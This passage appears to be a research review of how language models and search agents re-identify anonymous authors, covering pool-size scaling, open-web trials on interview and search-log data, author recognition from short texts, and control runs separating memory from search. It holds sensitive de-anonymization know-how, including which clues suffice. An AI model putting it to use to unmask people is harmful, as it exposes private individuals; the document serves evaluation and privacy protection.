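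Depending on the model, the most exposed author came up between 4.5 and 39 times as often as the researchers' benchmark for a random ranking. Even the model that was best at finding the right Reddit author placed 4,290 people in the top ten more than twice as often as expected. Authors whose embeddings lay near the average of the whole pool tended to rank highest for texts they had not written, so people whose writing is typical of the pool are the most likely to be wrongly suspected.

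Alipoormolabashi and colleagues measured which candidates reached a shortlist, but not which one a system finally named. A later reasoning stage might discard the wrong candidates who often appear there. But two systems with the same precision could still distribute their errors very differently across candidates. An evaluator can check this by counting the wrong matches each candidate receives.

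### From a test pool to a whole platform

A platform such as Reddit has many more users than any of these pools, so researchers have to extrapolate. Lermen and colleagues repeated the Hacker News test with smaller pools. At 90% precision, the full method's recall fell from 90.0% with ten candidates to 68.3% with 1,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. Recall with embedding search alone fell from 80.0% to 47.6% and then 26.6%.

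They fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size, $N$. For the full method, the line is

$$\text{recall (\%)} = 98.35 - 8.88\,\log_{10} N,$$

so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine points. The line gives 45% recall with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. Embedding search loses about 14 points for each tenfold increase and reaches zero before ten million. For the time-split data, the researchers fitted a line to three pool sizes, from 100 to 10,000, and projected about 35% recall at a million. They call this a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. In a summary for general readers, Lermen and colleagues are bolder and write that, with enough computing power, the methods "would already scale to entire platforms".

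Using the logarithm of pool size makes some sense because, if each detail rules out nine in ten wrong candidates, a pool ten times larger requires one more detail. Recall then drops by the share of people who had revealed just enough details to be matched in the smaller pool. The decline is a straight line only if people are spread evenly across the number of usable details they have revealed. If most have revealed about the same number, recall will stay high as the pool grows and then fall sharply.

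A good fit to the tested pools cannot rule out such a collapse. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) describes an attack on location and grocery-shopping records whose accuracy declined slowly as the dataset grew. A cubic curve in the logarithm of dataset size fitted the measurements almost perfectly, and the paper concluded that accuracy would probably remain high in most practical settings. But many curves can agree closely over the measured range and diverge beyond it.

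Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a better-founded method. They begin with exact matching, where people in the pool fall into groups that share the same known details. A person alone in a group is certain to be matched correctly, and a person in a group of four has a 25% chance. If $s_i$ is the size of person $i$'s group, the expected accuracy in a pool of $n$ people is

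$$\kappa(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{s_i}.$$

As the pool grows, the groups fill up and accuracy falls. In their model, two numbers determine how fast. Entropy measures how well the details distinguish people on average. Tail complexity describes how unevenly people are spread between common and rare combinations. Accuracy drops suddenly at a certain pool size when tail complexity is low and declines gradually when it is high. The researchers estimate both numbers from accuracy in small pools and use them to calculate accuracy in a large one.

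In one of their examples, a method is right 99% of the time with 100 candidates and 80% of the time with 1,000. For 10,000 candidates, the scaling law predicts 21%, while a straight line through the same two points, the kind Lermen and colleagues used, would predict 61%.

The model also qualifies the 33-bit rule for singling out anyone on Earth, which assumes that every combination of details is equally common. With 40 bits of entropy and the whole world as the pool, Rocher and colleagues calculate 99% accuracy if tail complexity is zero and 45% if it is one.

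They tested the law on 476 accuracy curves from published data and experiments. The most relevant curves are for methods that use machine learning to match noisy data, such as faces, movements and writing. For these methods, forecasts of accuracy were typically off by 10 percentage points for a pool ten times larger than the largest one measured, 18 points for one a hundred times larger, and 23 points for one a thousand times larger. A random guess for the thousand-fold pool was off by 29 points.

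Going from 89,000 Hacker News accounts to a million is an elevenfold increase, and going to 100 million is more than a thousandfold. Errors of the same size would put the 45% forecast for a million accounts at roughly 35% to 55%, and the error at 100 million would be nearly as large as the 27% forecast. This is only a rough guide, because the scaling law predicts accuracy when the system answers for every target, whereas Lermen and colleagues' lines predict recall at 90% precision. If evaluators also published plain accuracy at each pool size, others could fit the law to their results directly.

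In the best-known comparison from before language models, Rocher and colleagues examined a system that recognised authors by their writing, which its developers had tested on 500 people. Its effectiveness fell quickly once the pool exceeded 100 to 1,000 people, whereas they predicted that a face-recognition system would still identify 62% of people from among everyone on Earth. Lermen and colleagues' method relies mainly on what people say about themselves rather than on style, and it still had 55% recall at 90% precision with 89,000 candidates. It therefore works in larger pools than those in which the writing-style system became much less effective, but the results don't show whether it would scale as well as face recognition.

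The method's design could also make results depart from the line. The reason stage receives only a fixed shortlist, so it cannot recover a match that the search stage left out. In the time-split test, the right account was among the top 15 for about 80% of targets, so recall could not exceed that level however well the model reasoned. In a pool a hundred times larger, more of the right accounts would fall outside the top 15. An attacker could use a longer shortlist, but would have to pay for the model to read more candidates. The mix of people in the pool would also change. Hacker News attracts programmers, so 900,000 more accounts from a general platform might be easier to rule out than 900,000 more programmers.

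These forecasts change the size of the pool while keeping the match prior at 100%. For a real attacker, the two are connected. Someone who searches a few thousand accounts in one forum will find few lookalikes, but the target may well have no account there. Searching a whole platform makes the target more likely to be in the pool but also adds lookalikes, which raise the false-alarm rate at any given threshold. To estimate the risk on a real platform, an evaluator would need to vary pool size and match prior together and include targets who have no account on the platform.

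## Naming real people on the open web

Without a fixed pool of candidates, the model has only one person's text and a search engine, and must return a name or abstain.

The model usually begins a run by summarising what the author has stated or implied. It turns the summary into search queries, reads the results and collects possible names. It then compares each candidate with the remaining clues and names the best match, with a confidence rating. For the invented chemistry teacher, it might find a choir's concert programme and check whether any of the singers also appears on a school's staff page.

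Naming someone on the open web is harder to score than choosing them from a list. If the model abstains, the evaluator often can't tell whether it missed the teacher or whether no public page connects her to the clues. Recall counts only findable people, so evaluators can't calculate it until they establish who is findable. The result also depends on the search engine, which may rank the decisive page first one week and omit it the next. Lermen and colleagues say they could not separate their model's contribution from the search system's. A model may also name the right person without searching. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 unpublished conference reviews without web access.

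The biggest difficulty is that the right answer may be unknown. Researchers have run open-web trials with and without known answers, and the two kinds produce very different evidence.

### Interviews, forum accounts and search logs

In December 2025, Anthropic published redacted interviews about AI at work, including 125 with scientists. An AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. A project described that fully is a strong quasi-identifier, because few people study the same problem with the same methods.

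In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to select the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. An agent then searched for the publications and rated its confidence in each match on a five-level scale. The model's refusals did not prevent the search or the ratings. Seven interviews received the top rating, and Li accepted six of those matches after reading the transcripts and publications. The project described in the seventh interview was probably still under review, and the agent had found earlier papers by some of the same authors.

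Li matched six interviews to publications rather than directly to people. Some of the publications were theses, which have one author and so identify the interviewee. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interview also reveals the speaker's role.

A match could embarrass a scientist or cause more serious harm, because some interviewees had doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules. Li wrote to Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li argues that participants may still have expected anonymity, since the script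 for the general workforce interviews included a promise not to attribute anything to them personally.

Lermen and colleagues began with people whose names they knew. Their largest set was 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model removed anything that would lead a searcher straight to the user, such as a username, a personal website or the name of a software project they had founded. It kept employers, colleagues' names and local cafés, because searching for a café doesn't reveal who its customers are. The researchers also tried two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics whose usernames contained their real names and one of software engineers who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs. Finally, they ran the agent on 33 of the interviewed scientists.

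| People | Tried | Named correctly | Named wrongly | No name given | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit software engineers | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 (27%), judged by hand | 2, judged by hand | 22 | 82% |

The Hacker News counts add up to 337, so one case is unaccounted for. The two Reddit precision figures differ, but they are based on 18 and 10 names, and their margins of error, roughly 49% to 88% and 60% to 98%, overlap heavily. A plausible reason for the low share of software engineers named is that many had discussed their careers in general terms, which left little to search for once the direct identifiers were gone.

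Ko and colleagues ran a web-searching agent on three sets of records that had no answer key. From the 2006 AOL search logs, they took long histories that contained clues to a location and removed those in which people seemed to have searched for their own names. They then selected 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. For 10 of the 40, the agent proposed a name that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. In some of these cases, searches about a business matched a public register, and in others the title of a creative project or a competition result matched a published record.

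They also corroborated six identities from the scientists' interviews, the same number as Li. Because neither team disclosed names, nobody can tell whether these are the same six people. In one case, the agent found that an interviewee's description of their approach to research nearly matched the wording of a scholar's public profile.

Their third set came from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions. A model chose 30 conversations that touched on private matters, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. The agent received all 30 together and named a member of the researchers' own group, which was the source of the conversations. A chance match with a stranger is therefore very unlikely, but the result is weaker evidence that the agent didn't confuse two colleagues with the same employer and research topic, because the researchers had no record of who wrote each session.

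In October 2026, Wen and Li reported on all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced confident answers naming 61 individuals and three businesses, while another 60 answers pointed to the published dataset. They reran those 60, and 11 produced a person. They then tested the 72 interviews that had produced a person with repeated runs, and in 42 the same name recurred in at least three of four runs, as their rule required. A separate series of searches for interviewees' published work added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the interviews.

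The other 30 names were not necessarily wrong, since a later search may have missed the right page. But about four in ten of the names tested repeatedly did not recur often enough, which is a good reason not to trust a single run.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The reported success rates in these trials range from 3% to 67%. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose their cases.

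Li found six matches, which is 25% of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work but 4.8% of all 125 interviews with scientists. Lermen and colleagues reported nine matches, which is 27% of the 33 interviews they tried and 7.2% of the 125. They estimate that their agent found 50% more matches than Li's, but it also tried 38% more interviews, and the share matched per attempt was almost the same. The higher count may be due as much to a broader selection of interviews as to a better agent.

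The AOL result has a similar problem. The 25% applies to histories that the researchers picked because they looked identifiable, and the size of the group they picked from is unclear. Ko and colleagues report about 1.6 million histories of more than 200 searches each, which is impossible because the release covered only 657,426 accounts. The figure may be a count of searches. For the chat logs, the agent named at least one in twelve of the people who could have written the conversations, compared with about 3% when the rate is calculated as one match in 30 conversations.

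Another trial on search data shows how much the identification rate can depend on a study's design. European law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders could find particular people in that data. The researchers started with 98,501 named people who had taken part in conferences, sports events and similar activities, built profiles of them from public sources, and looked for each person's searches. Google checked the suspected matches and confirmed about 93, or 0.094% of the people sought.

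That is roughly one 270th of the AOL rate, but the Google task was harder, so the difference doesn't measure how much safer search data has become. The AOL agent read months of one person's searches and could pick anyone who fitted the clues. The Google data contained fragments of at most three related searches and left out names that few users had searched for. The team also had to find specific people in it, whom they had not selected for having distinctive searches.

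A test's difficulty also depends on who removed the identifiers. Lermen and colleagues stripped the Hacker News profiles themselves, by their own rules, and would probably have found fewer than 226 people if they had also removed employers and coworkers' names. The interviewed scientists, by contrast, had been told they could leave out identifying details, and Anthropic had redacted others before any researcher saw the text.

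The 3.4% figure covers the scientists, 1,000 people from the general workforce and 125 creative professionals. The confirmed share was highest among scientists, whose work is publicly indexed, and only three of the creative professionals passed. Wen and Li relied mostly on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and required repeated agreement. A stronger model or a looser rule might well have produced more matches.

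Results depend on when the test is run, because the web changes. An interview about an unpublished paper may be impossible to match until the paper comes out. Articles about the dataset also accumulate and crowd the search results. Repeating the test a year later would therefore involve searching a somewhat different web, and any improvement could come from new pages rather than a better model.

Finally, some counts are checked against known answers, while others depend on a reader's opinion. Lermen and colleagues marked a name as wrong only when the named person's public profile contradicted the transcript, which happened for two scientists. A wrong name that contradicted nothing would have passed. If three of the nine accepted names were wrong, precision would be 55% instead of 82%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their interview trial or of Li's.

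### What a corroborated count establishes

Ko and colleagues use the term "confirmed linkage count" for the number of cases in which the agent named a specific person and independent public evidence supported the name.

A count like this can show that identification happens. One well-supported match disproves the claim that everyone in a set of records is anonymous. It also shows which clues were enough to identify someone, and that a general-purpose agent could combine them. This may be all the evidence a company needs to decide whether to publish a dataset.

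The count of 43 matches in the interviews can't establish how often identification happens, because that also depends on how many interviewees were findable. Suppose 34 of the matches are correct. If 40 interviewees were findable, the agent found 85% of them, and a better agent could expose only six more. If 200 were findable, it found 17%, and a better agent could expose many more.

The count of confirmed matches also favors people who are easy to check. A reader can compare an interview with a professor's list of publications. A nurse or a warehouse manager may have no comparable record, so a correct guess about them would stay unconfirmed and not be counted. A high share of professors among the confirmed matches therefore reflects both how easily the agent finds them and how easily a reader can confirm the result.

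Counts can still support some comparisons. If two agents work on the same records in the same month, and the same people check their answers without knowing which agent gave them, a result of 10 matches for one agent and 25 for the other is informative. It would be much less informative if each team had checked its own agent's answers.

### Confirming a match without exposing the person

The most reliable way to check an identification is to ask someone who already knows the person's name. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 people in Switzerland who gave their names and home and work addresses and agreed to let an agent try to identify them. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around those addresses, and the agent had to work out from public sources whose phone it was. They kept the answers on a separate system the agent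 could not reach, and tuned the method on six other traces before the final test.

Volunteers can also confirm things about themselves that no outsider could. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026), consenting volunteers judged dossiers that an agent had compiled about them. One dossier gave overlapping dates for two relationships, and the volunteer confirmed that the overlap revealed an infidelity they had thought well hidden. A reader with only the public sources could not have ruled out a wrong date. The agent started with each volunteer's name, so the trial measured profiling rather than identification, but volunteers could check a proposed name in the same way.

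If the people in a dataset did not volunteer, the organisation holding the data may still know who they are. Google could confirm matches for d'Entremont and colleagues without revealing anyone's identity to another party. But the holder may have a stake in the answer. A company defending its own release has a reason to reject matches, and one opposing a forced release has a reason to accept them. Li sent Anthropic a few of the interview matches to verify, but does not report that the company's reply confirmed them.

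If nobody can supply the answer, the evaluator has to rely on evidence, and some of the obvious evidence is circular. An agent that searched for a chemist who sings in a choir will return a chemist who sings in a choir, so those two clues are weak evidence that it found the right one. Clues that the agent never saw are more useful. If the evaluator holds back three independent details that each fit one in ten wrong candidates, all three will fit only one wrong candidate in a thousand.

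These points suggest a procedure for records without an answer key.

1. Before the run, write down what will count as a match, and hold back several details from each text.
2. Run the agent several times, and pass on only the names that recur.
3. Ask the data holder to answer yes, no or unknown for each name, through one contact who already has access to the identities.
4. Where the holder cannot answer, have two reviewers separately compare the candidate with the details held back. If they disagree or the evidence is thin, record the case as unresolved.
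5. Do not write to the candidate to ask. A message to the right person reveals that their anonymity has failed, perhaps to whoever shares their inbox, and a message to the wrong person tells a stranger about somebody else's private text.
6. Keep names apart from the transcripts while the work lasts, publish only totals, and delete the names once the checks are finished.

Holding back details makes the task harder for the agent, so the result will understate what an attacker with the full text could do. An evaluator can reduce this effect by holding back details that help verify a candidate but are poor search terms, such as the year someone changed jobs.

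The procedure still lets the evaluator and the reviewers learn some names. The data holder can prevent this by running the agent on its own systems and releasing only the totals, but outsiders would then have to trust the holder's count.

### Reporting abstentions and wrong names

The Swiss trial's reporting is a good example to follow because it accounts for every attempt. Thees and colleagues searched the web by hand to determine how fully each participant could be identified, then compared their findings with the agent's.

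| What the hand search found possible | Agent named one person | Agent named a household | Agent gave no identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying one person | 18, all correct | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Identifying a household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No identification | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 14 | 16 |

The agent gave 19 names, 18 of them correct, for a precision of 95%. Its recall was 72% among the 25 findable people and 42% among all 43. Readers could judge the agent very differently if they saw only one of these figures.

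The table also shows that the agent gave a wrong name for one of the 18 participants whom the hand search could not narrow down to one person. This false-alarm rate of about 6% is very uncertain, and the result is compatible with anything from 1% to 26%. More than half of the participants were findable, but if only one person in twenty were, the same rates would reduce precision to about 41%. The trial ran each case only once, so it does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

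Counting all seven of the agent's abstentions as plain failures would overstate how well those people were protected. In five cases, the agent missed a findable person and gave no identification, but in two of those five it had found the right name and withheld it because the evidence seemed too weak. A less cautious attacker would have had both names. In the other two cases, the agent stopped at a household, but it was the right household, so the agent had at least the right surname.

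Refusals also need a separate count. Lermen and colleagues report 22 "refusals or abstentions" for the interviews as a single figure. An abstention suggests the clues or search results were insufficient, while a refusal shows only that the model declined the request as worded. If most of the 22 were refusals, another model might have named many more scientists.

Unresolved cases call for a range. With $C$ confirmed names, $W$ wrong names and $U$ names that nobody could settle, precision lies between

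$$\frac{C}{C+W+U} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{C+U}{C+W+U}.$$

For Li's seven top-rated matches, six accepted and one unresolved, the range is 86% to 100%, but this treats Li's own judgement as confirmation. If only someone who knew the interviewee's identity could confirm a match, all seven would be unresolved and the range would be zero to 100%. The way researchers count uncertain matches can affect a decision about releasing data. When d'Entremont and colleagues counted only confirmed matches, the risk was one fifth of the threshold below which they considered it insignificant. In some scenarios, such as one that counted every uncertain match as correct, the risk exceeded that threshold.

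Evaluations should count the people an agent wrongly names as well as the cases it fails. In their test on synthetic interviews, Wen and Li sort answers into four groups: correct, false positive, a generic description without a name, and no candidate. This separates harmless failures from those that implicate a bystander. But an answer counts as correct if any name in it is right, so a list of five names can count as a success even if four belong to uninvolved people. The scoring also compares only names, so it could accept a different person with the same name. An evaluator can avoid both problems by requiring one final answer tied to a particular public profile, and by reporting how many uninvolved people the agent named along the way.

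## Separating inference from memory and search

A model that correctly names the author of a text may have reasoned from the clues, found the name on a web page, or relied on model memory, meaning what it learned about the person during training. The invented chemistry teacher could be identified in any of these ways. Her passing remarks might lead a model to the choir's concert programme. If she also writes a popular science blog, the model might recognise her without searching.

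The remedy depends on how the model got the name. If it came from a web page, taking the page down or blocking it in search results may stop the next attempt. If the model inferred it from details in the text, whoever publishes the text can edit those details before publication. If the model learned about the teacher in training, nobody can delete what it learned. Its developer can train it to decline such requests or leave her blog out of the next model's training data, but neither step affects open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

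Many correct answers combine inference, memory and search. Reasoning can narrow a description until it fits one person, but the name usually has to come from a page, a list of candidates or the model's memory. An evaluator therefore has to remove one source at a time and measure what the model can still do, rather than sort correct answers by source.

### AgentDoxx with and without search

Wen and Li designed AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews with people from a Reddit forum, to allow this comparison. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each interview, in which the person answers eight questions about using AI at work, modelled on Anthropic's real interviews. About 31% of the facts collected from the web are stated in the interviews, and another 22% are implied. Two other models flagged possible problems, such as remaining identifiers, and human reviewers checked the flagged interviews. For example,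 the reviewers deleted a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker only worked there. When 30 people tried to tell these interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings for reasoning and search, and told every model to identify the interviewee. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. The researchers also ran four models without search. Three of them, the open-weight Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified 15% to 28% of the people, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%.

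The people in AgentDoxx are more likely than most to be in a model's memory, because they had all sought some public attention. Blocking the Reddit forum in the search results did not remove it from the models' training data. The 15% to 28% therefore can't be applied to people who have never written publicly under their own names.

The difference between a model's scores with and without search doesn't exactly measure what search contributes, because models work differently when they can't look anything up. Kimi K3, for example, produced about 6,100 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per interview without search and 3,700 with it. The run without search shows what the model can do when it has to rely on memory, which may be more than memory contributes when search is available.

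Search also affected how confident the models were. They often gave several names for one interview, so for the six strongest configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of all the names were correct. Keeping only the names that a model had marked as high or very high confidence raised precision to between 89% and 97%. With search, Kimi K3 gave a name with that confidence for 39.4% of the interviews. Without search, it did so for only 12.3%, with about the same precision. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and the precision of its "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker who has learned to trust a model's confidence when it can search may therefore be misled when it can't.

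Results also varied by occupation. On average across the configurations, confident answers correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's institution, field and publications together fit only one person, while many actors are credited in the same film. The synthetic interviews may have widened the gap, since the interviews with actors included only about a quarter of the facts collected about those actors.

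### Whether the name came before the evidence

Researchers can also use the logs of queries and results to separate memory from search. If a model puts the right name in a query before any result has contained it, it can't have read the name in the results. Wen and Li call this corroboration, because the model already had a candidate and was checking it. If the name appears in a result first and in a query later, they call it discovery.

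Kimi K3 reached the right name by corroboration in 22.4% of the interviews and by discovery in 19.1%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the rates were 20.9% and 20.8%. For the other three of the five best configurations, discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration. Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on search.

Wen and Li tested these labels by rerunning Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash without search. The models still gave the right name in 81% and 80% of the corroboration cases, but in only 25% and 18% of the discovery cases. The labels therefore separate the two routes fairly well, and they imply that a defence aimed only at search would leave roughly half of these two models' successes intact.

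Some cases will still have the wrong label. A model may suspect a particular director but search for a film's plot instead of the director's name. If the expected page then appears, the method labels the case a discovery. This probably happened in some of the discovery cases that the model still answered correctly without search. The opposite error is possible when a page mentions a film without its director, and the model remembers who made it and searches for that person. The method would label this corroboration, although search supplied the decisive clue. The method also leaves out correct answers whose name the model never put in a query, which account for about six percentage points of Kimi K3's accuracy.

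Once the right name had appeared in a search result, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the interviews. Wen and Li conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. However, a model that guesses the right name before searching for it will almost always "retrieve" it, because searching for a name usually brings up pages that contain it. The 91.2% therefore probably overstates how well a model can pick out an unfamiliar person from a page of results.

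### Recognising a writer from 125 words

A model may also recognise an author who reveals almost nothing about themselves. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft about a television series and asked who had written it. She reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. In her first post about the tests, on 17 April, she mentioned samples of 1,000 words (reproduced in SFist, 2026).

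To rule out a leak from her account, Piper used incognito mode, asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer, and ran it again through the API, the interface that programmers use. Such a leak did affect one reader who tried her passage. Claude kept naming writers listed in the reader's saved preferences, but repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper" after the reader deleted the list. In the discussion of *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, another user said that Claude could identify them from their saved instructions alone.

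The tests don't show that Claude recognised Piper's style. The draft was clearly the start of a political column, which narrowed the list of likely authors, and Piper notes that the college essay mentioned competitive debating, which she has written about. Claude's own explanations were little help. One was that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. She thinks the models make up such reasons afterwards.

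Some of the successes may also have a simpler explanation. The blogger justismills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argued that Piper is the best-known writer in a particular niche, so a model may give her name for anything written in that style. Piper's own tests lend this some support. When she submitted messages by a friend who publishes little, Claude failed to name the friend but guessed Piper and another member of the same circle. A model that gave Piper's name for every text from that niche would score perfectly on a test made up only of her writing. To detect this, an evaluator has to include similar texts by other people and count how often the model names her.

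Less famous writers have reported mixed results. Claude could not identify justismills even from a published post. In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one writer said Opus 4.8 had recognised them from 500 words of an unpublished post, while another had noticed a decline since Opus 4.7.

### Why much-published authors are a special case

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) reports a controlled version of this test, which included the 15,000 conference reviews mentioned earlier. The researchers collected 18,677 texts that either had never been public or had appeared after the models' training data ended. The models had no search engine or list of candidates. The researchers mostly used the API because, in an early run, Anthropic's coding program had quoted the account holder's email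 address when naming the author of a text.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much an author had published. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 4% of stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and for every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. It gave the right username for 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not posted in the same community in the past year, and for 69% of comments by those with more than 500 posts. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy at attributing quotations also rose with the author's fame, most strongly for the best models.

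Desai and colleagues also gave the models each name alone and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76% of reviews by people whose names it had rated 3, and of none by people whose names it had rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its success better than the number of posts did.

These results explain why Piper's experience doesn't carry over to most people. In effect, the model already contains a pool of candidates that includes much-published authors and many samples of their writing. Someone who has published nothing is not in that pool, so the model can't name them without search. For authors in the pool, the threat is greater than the average accuracy suggests, because Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more, which it did for about a quarter of its answers.

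### Style and subject matter

Even when a model recognises an author from memory, the author's subject may matter more than their style. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent research papers. Opus 5.5 named at least one author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The last increase can't be attributed to style alone, because the full text also adds methods and citations. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work but only 17% of the others.

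In another test, a model rewrote texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. On private reviews that six researchers had contributed, the accuracy of two models fell from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. The models therefore seem to rely on wording much more when identifying who wrote a review than who wrote a paper, although rewriting may also have removed some telling details.

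A list of candidates makes it even easier to mistake a match on subject for recognition of an author. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the titles and abstracts of papers that came out after the models were trained and asked which of five researchers had written each one. The model Qwen2.5-72B was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance. The nearly fourfold improvement that Gloire and Mitra report is relative to the graduate researchers, who did worse than chance.

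Gloire and Mitra then varied the four wrong candidates. For each paper, they took the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of the model's confidence, and checked whether the group included the true author.

| Wrong candidates | Average size of the group | Group includes the author | Expected from a random group of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in unrelated fields | 1.8 | 84% | 36% |
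| Researchers on similar topics | 1.95 | 62% | 39% |
| Researchers on the most similar topics | 2.8 | 51% | 56% |

Gloire and Mitra conclude that signs of authorship persist even among closely matched candidates. The last row doesn't support this, because a random group of the same size would have done at least as well. The model seems to have mainly matched papers to people who work on the same topic.

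### The contamination objection

Memory could also have inflated Lermen and colleagues' results. They suspect that most models' training data include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. Their Hacker News test seems especially vulnerable, because the researchers removed LinkedIn links from the text that a model might have learned in training.

They reply that extra reasoning improved the results. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 5.2% with low reasoning effort and 8.5% with high effort. Later results from Desai and colleagues weaken this argument. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had rated as a little familiar, its accuracy without search rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. The size of this gain is uncertain because the group had only 19 accounts. For very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed close to 90%. Extra reasoning appears to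 help a model retrieve information it has only partly memorized, so an improvement with effort doesn't rule out memory.

Lermen and colleagues also argue that the threat would be no less real if models relied on memory, since many social media platforms are in the training data anyway. This is a good reply to the question of whether Reddit users are at risk, but it is less helpful to a hospital or company that wants to know whether it can safely release records no model has seen.

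### Famous people and court rulings

In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested models on texts about people the models had probably learned about in training and people they probably had not. They replaced the names in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with a blank and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 succeeded on 71% of the biographies under a lenient rule that allowed five guesses and accepted a match with any part of the name. They then tested models on 7,673 anonymised rulings by Switzerland's highest court. Only two small models, both trained on legal text, identified anyone correctly, and they identified the same person.

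The gap exists partly because GPT-4 kept answering that the person was not in the text instead of guessing. The researchers gave it only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses. They suggest that OpenAI may have trained it to protect privacy. If so, its answers don't show whether it could have identified the people.

A smaller experiment separated knowledge from reasoning more clearly. Nyffenegger and colleagues identified the people in seven rulings by hand, using newspaper articles. No model could name any of the seven from the ruling alone. The researchers then had software search about 1,700 articles, roughly 1,000 of them unrelated, and give the models the most relevant passages. With these passages, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for five of the seven people. It could already reason from the clues but had lacked the facts. A low score without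 search can therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can supply the missing articles.

The researchers also paraphrased the Wikipedia biographies to check whether the models were recognising the exact wording. The average score of five of the better models fell only from 0.35 to 0.33, so word-for-word memory of the pages was probably not the main cause of their scores. But paraphrasing can't rule out memory of the person, because a reworded biography of a famous politician still describes that politician.

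### A minimum set of control runs

The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, describe a comparison that would be an ideal control for memory. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), an assessor compares what can be inferred about a person from two versions of the data, one produced with that person's records and one without. Evaluators can't retrain a commercial model to leave out one person's data, but they can approximate the comparison by using texts written after the model's training and including people the model doesn't know.

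Six runs would separate the main explanations for a correct name. All of them should use new sessions without account details or saved preferences.

| Run | What the model receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The text and a search engine | Overall capability |
| No search | The text alone | What memory and reasoning can achieve together |
| Name only | The person's name, with a question about how familiar it is | Whether the model is likely to remember the person |
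| Facts only | A list of the facts in the text, without search | How much the author's wording contributed |
| Evidence supplied | The text and the relevant pages, mixed with unrelated ones | Whether the model could reach the name if it had the facts |
| Other authors | Similar texts by other people, some of whom nobody could identify | Default guesses and false alarms |

The first five runs should cover the same people, and the evaluator should compare the results case by case and count refusals separately. *Truesight*, a LessWrong proposal for a benchmark of this kind, suggests finer tests of style, such as shuffling the sentences or masking names. It also recommends recruiting authors whose writing has never been in any training data.

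Each condition needs several runs. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it got about 12% of the comments right in some runs and wrong in others. With only one run per condition, an evaluator could mistake this variation for an effect of removing search.

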